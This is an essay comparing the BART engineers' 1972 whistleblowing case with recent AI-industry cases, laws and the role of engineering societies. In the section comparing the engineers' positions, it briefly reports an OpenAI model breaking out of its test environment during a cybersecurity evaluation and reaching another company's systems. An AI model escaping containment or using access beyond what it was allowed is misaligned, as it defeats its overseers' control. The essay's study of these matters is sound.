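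A later NSPE ruling, however, suggests that the three engineers did too little. TU Delft's *2.2.4 NSPE Verdict* describes the case of a city engineer who told council members about a danger to public health. NSPE decided that she had not reported it to the "proper authorities". BART's board resembled the council, because it ran the service that it was supposed to check. By this standard, the engineers should have gone to the state's Public Utilities Commission after the board voted to reject their criticisms. BART fired them about a week after that vote, so they had little time to do so as employees. The ruling also relies on a later code, which referred to "such other authority as may be appropriate".

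### The case for management

Anderson, Perrucci, Schendel and Trachtman's *Divided Loyalties* (1980) gives the fullest account of management's side. According to the publisher's description, the engineers were dismissed for "insubordination and other organizational sins". The same four researchers published an article that year in *Social Problems* whose title describes whistleblowing as professionals' resistance to organisational authority.

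Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* describes a dilemma for managers, because a whistleblower may bring an organisation useful information but also challenges the authority of the people who run it. Each of the three BART engineers saw only part of the project, and managers could not reopen every technical decision that an employee disagreed with. Because the engineers went to Helix in secret, their accusations also reached the directors before Stokes could answer them. When the board heard both sides, it supported him by a large majority.

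These are good reasons to want complaints to go through managers first, but the engineers had already taken theirs to managers. Their superiors had years to give Hjortsvang a written answer and never did. The charge of insubordination is also weak unless the three disobeyed an order, and a warning to "watch out" is hardly an order not to speak to a director. Stokes himself answered to the board, so an employee who tells the board about a danger is being loyal to the organisation, even if the general manager doesn't like it.

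Unger says in *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* that the book mainly presents management's point of view. Both the book and his comment call for some caution. He was the engineers' leading advocate, and managers had told him almost nothing. The book's four researchers had interviewed managers and directors repeatedly, as well as the engineers, and had used court depositions. A book that finally recorded the managers' reasons might well have seemed one-sided to him. The book's publisher also describes the engineers' action as an effort "to serve the public welfare", which does not fit a simple defence of BART.

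### The false denial

Management's best point is that the engineers lied when they denied having prompted Helix. Unger wrote in 1973 that there was no sign they had done anything improper. In a later postscript he acknowledged that the denial weakened their lawsuit, but he did not revise his earlier judgement. *Vivian Weil, a thinker among techies*, a profile of an American engineering ethicist, puts more emphasis on the lie. It presents BART as a cautionary tale in which the engineers circulated an anonymous memo, went over their supervisors' heads and lost their jobs for insubordination and for "initially lying".

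The lie hurt the engineers in court because it gave BART a reason for the dismissals that had nothing to do with safety. Even under the jury instruction that IEEE proposed, they would have had to ask jurors to trust them over an employer they admitted deceiving. Unger's later advice to engineers about exaggerated claims also applies here: "if you make one little mistake, they'll focus on that to discredit you".

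The engineers feared dismissal, and they were soon dismissed. Sanders (2013), in *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report (Digest Summary)*, summarises an argument that whistleblowing sometimes requires deception, which can then serve "a larger and more profound truth". Dina Rasor, an investigator of Pentagon fraud whom Kumagai interviewed, advises whistleblowers to stay anonymous if they can, so that attention stays on the fraud rather than on them. Keeping one's name out of a report is less serious than denying involvement when asked directly, but at BART the difference was small in practice because an engineer who refused to answer would have given himself away.

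On the other side, a safety warning often depends on trust in the person who gives it, and NSPE's code called for "the highest standards of integrity". Secrecy also weakened the warning, because the directors had to hear the criticisms from Burfine and could not question the people who had seen the problems.

The engineers' fear of dismissal largely excuses their lie, but the lie was still wrong. They lied about who had spoken to Helix, not about the trains, and the lie put no passenger in danger. BART could fairly have reprimanded them for it. Firing them without a hearing is much harder to defend, because a hearing was the obvious way to find out whether management was punishing the lie or the warning.

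## How far does the case apply to engineers at AI companies?

Writers on AI whistleblowing rarely use BART as an example. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares AI with Napster, the music-sharing service that already had imitators before the courts settled whether it was legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) takes its precedents from the financial laws that followed the Enron scandal and the 2008 crash. In Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader names AI as an unregulated field and recalls a whistleblowers' conference he convened in 1971. He does not mention BART, which fired the engineers a year later.

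BART appears as a precedent in arguments about what engineering societies owe their members. Elden used it in 2015 to press IEEE to restore its ethics support, and in *Review of Engineers for Change* (2013), Unger called IEEE's intervention a "good start". Neither was writing about AI. Konstantis and Tsakalakis analyse BART and mention AI in their abstract, but only as one of several fields where ethics matters to engineers.

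One likely reason for the lack of discussion is that most writing on AI whistleblowers argues for new laws, and the BART case produced neither a statute nor a court ruling. There is no settled view of what the case means for AI engineers, so any comparison has to rest on the details.

### The right-to-warn letter

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

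A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They asked the companies to drop agreements that bar criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Like De George's conditions, these requests put internal channels first, but the signatories asked for a right to warn and did not argue that engineers have a duty to do so.

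### The dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court, claiming that xAI had fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about the safety of its chatbot, Grok. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those instructions, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. He says Ba fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. These are one side's allegations, and Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject.

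On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and reports that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes, according to Huo's NPR report, *Fired OpenAI employees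 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real complaint about confidentiality and still treat an outspoken critic more harshly than it would anyone else. BART's managers also accused the engineers of a leak, and evidence that Helix was probably the source came out only later, which is a reason to be slow to accept either version of the OpenAI dismissals. IEEE's proposed jury instruction would have suited such a dispute because it allowed for mixed motives.

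Another OpenAI dismissal raises the same problem of motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the allegation.

Nobody knows how often AI companies retaliate against staff who raise concerns. The nearest figures come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries. Between 17 and 20 of them (57–67%) suffered retaliation; the range reflects cases where the facts were unclear. Whistleblowing damaged the career prospects of 43–57%. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, so BART is not among them.

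The two researchers drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, and only from those whose reports had some success. The sample leaves out people whose warnings had no effect and those who never spoke up. Retaliation may also help make a whistleblower well known, which would raise the rate of retaliation in the sample. The study shows that what happened to the BART engineers was common among famous whistleblowers, but it can't be used to estimate an AI engineer's odds of losing a job.

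### How the engineers' positions compare

The BART engineers could appeal to a public board, which discussed their concerns at an open meeting. The directors of an AI company are not public officials and meet in private, so an engineer who persuades one of them cannot count on a public hearing. If Kim's account is right, he lost his job before he could reach his company's leaders. But a public board is only a partial advantage, since BART's board sided with management.

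The evidence for a warning also differs. An engineer could test automatic train control by putting a car on the track and checking whether the system detected it. Some AI dangers can be tested in much the same way. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An engineer with records of such a test could come close to meeting De George's requirement of documents that would convince an impartial observer.

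Other warnings are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, or about what many people will do with a model after its release. Kim's lawsuit, for example, refers to "proliferating weapons of mass destruction". Reasonable experts can disagree about such a claim even with access to all the company's documents. The BART case differs in degree, since Hjortsvang's best-known claim was also a forecast. But tests and later service could show within a few years whether he was right, with minor injuries to some passengers. For the worst AI risks, waiting for that kind of proof would defeat the purpose of the warning.

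AI engineers can also have more to lose by speaking. The BART engineers reportedly settled for $75,000 between them (roughly $440,000 in 2024 dollars), and Kokotajlo alone risked more than four times that amount. The OpenAI agreements would also have silenced people after they left, even about facts that were already public. Hjortsvang and Bruder gave interviews about BART in 1974, two years after it fired them. Much of what is known about the case comes from the three engineers' own accounts, which an agreement like OpenAI's might have prevented.

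The argument for secrecy is stronger at an AI company than it was at BART. Telling the public that a train might misread its speed command did not help anyone cause a crash. A detailed public account of how a model assists with a cyberattack could help an attacker, and Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that an overly broad law could protect such disclosures. Such a law could also let a competitor obtain a company's technical secrets by hiring its staff. These risks are a reason to raise concerns confidentially with people who can act, as the BART engineers did at first, but they do not justify a ban on all criticism.

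The BART engineers had uneven ties to professional bodies, and AI engineers' ties are probably weaker. Bruder had a licence and a state society he could call, and Hjortsvang belonged to IEEE. Building AI models generally requires no engineering licence, and many who do it may never have joined a professional society or accepted its code. Few have a union. Unger wrote in 2013 that the only engineering union he knew of was the one at Boeing, which is why he saw the professional societies as important potential allies.

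But those societies have a conflict of interest, which may explain why CSPE withdrew from the BART case. Nader recalls that the car industry's suppression of dissent on safety carried over to the "industry-controlled" Society of Automotive Engineers. Any large computing society will have members at the leading AI companies, some in senior positions. If it backed a dismissed engineer, it would side against other members' employer.

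### What the law protects

An example adapted from Bullock and Arnold shows a limit of the law. A company finds in internal tests that its new model, with a little coaxing, can plan cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. It releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around. An engineer in California reports this confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires her. The company says nothing false and breaks no law, whereas in the original example it lies about its test results, which might itself be illegal.

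Labor Code section 1102.5, the main statute for AI workers in California, protects public and private employees who report a violation of a law or regulation, either inside the company or to the government. It would not help her because she has no violation to report. The public policy exception is also doubtful protection because California's courts tie it to existing law. Kim's lawsuit seems to have been written with this limit in mind, since it ties a warning about danger to a breach of the law. Kim alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

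California narrowed the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. It protects some warnings even where the company has broken no other law, but only if the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft had set it at 100 people. The engineer in the example expects tens of millions of dollars in damage, which is far below the threshold, so she would have to reasonably argue that the attacks would also kill or injure more than 50 people. At BART, the crash of a full train might have met the threshold, but the Fremont accident was far too small.

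The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover her. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and would set no minimum number of deaths. She could report to an appropriate government official or inside the company, and no employment contract could waive her rights. A similar standard has protected federal employees for decades, and Illinois applies one to all employees in the state. A federal law also protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions.

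Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with its coverage extended to contractors. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the amendment's outcome may not be known until then.

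Federal action could also leave AI engineers with less protection. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition opposed any federal measure that would override state AI laws, because of the threat to whistleblowers. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, even an engineer who feared a catastrophe could lose her protection.

The federal bill would do less for the researchers OpenAI fired. Bullock and Arnold note that it does not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and will probably not cover fears of "highly speculative future harms". If OpenAI fired the three for giving information to an outside safety organisation, the bill might not have protected them, and it would not cover public posts. The BART engineers' approach to Helix would probably have qualified as an internal report, but showing the same papers to Burfine,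 the outside consultant, might not have.

### What an engineering society could do

Professional codes already call for engineers to disclose dangers. IEEE's current code commits members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". "Might" covers forecasts as well as proven faults, although the clause doesn't name a recipient. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page presents a joint software engineering code from IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which calls for disclosure of actual or potential dangers to appropriate people or authorities. Under ACM's own code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders fail to act on a risk, but careless reports can also do harm. None of these codes requires an AI company to keep employing an engineer who follows it.

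IEEE's reporting line is a poor fit for an engineer in that position. IEEE's *WHAT TO KNOW BEFORE SUBMITTING A REPORT* limits it to conduct with "a clear connection to IEEE policies, operations, or interests" and rules out legal advice. A dispute between a member and an AI company would rarely qualify. IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* describes work that is largely educational, along with reviews of members' conduct, and acknowledges that ethical failures can come from "institutional pressures that engineers are not always prepared to resist". Education may help engineers recognise such pressure, but it doesn't financially support someone who has been fired for resisting it.

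A professional society could file a brief in Kim's lawsuit, as IEEE did in the BART case in 1975. Both cases were filed in the same state court system, and the society could follow IEEE's approach by supporting the principle without deciding whether Grok was dangerous. But the argument would have to rest on more than the profession's code. A brief might do more good by explaining to the judge what safety testing a competent AI engineer would expect.

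AI employees have begun to file court briefs without the backing of a professional society. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). In March 2026, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI backed their rival Anthropic in its suit against the US government over its designation as a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Both briefs show that some AI employees will take a public position in court, though neither was filed for a dismissed colleague.

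Money might matter more than legal argument. The BART engineers settled partly because they were running short of money. IEEE had a legal support fund for ethics cases until it shut down its support programmes in the late 1990s, and Elden wants the fund restored. A fund could let a dismissed engineer hold out for a ruling, which the BART case never produced.

Technical review would be the hardest service to revive. CSPE's reviewers could examine and judge the BART complaints themselves, and IEEE later did the same for Edgerton and Castro, but the evidence about an AI model is probably confidential. Federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't extend to disclosures to a panel of engineers, so an employee who gave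 one internal test results could face the same accusation OpenAI made against its three researchers.

To get around this, the government could receive the evidence while the society supplies the expertise. The Institute for Law & AI proposes an official channel that can handle sensitive disclosures securely, and Beri and Baker want a whistleblower office to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report. A society could recommend independent reviewers to such an office. It could also publish a description of adequate testing, which would not require any company's secrets and would give an impartial observer a standard for judging a complaint.

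In June 2025, 22 groups signed a letter supporting the federal bill. The list published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office includes whistleblower organisations, consumer groups and AI policy groups, but no engineering society. That doesn't mean the societies oppose the bill, and they may not have been asked to sign. Still, signing would have cost far less than a lawsuit and wouldn't have committed them to a view on any individual engineer's claims.

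Other groups now do some of the work that IEEE's ethics hotline once did. AIWI refers AI employees to pro bono lawyers, and the Government Accountability Project has offered whistleblowers free representation since 1977. Jacob Hilton, one of the twelve former OpenAI employees, advises people to organise with colleagues, plan before they speak and get legal advice, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*. The BART engineers did organise, but they had no safe answer ready when management asked who had gone to Helix.
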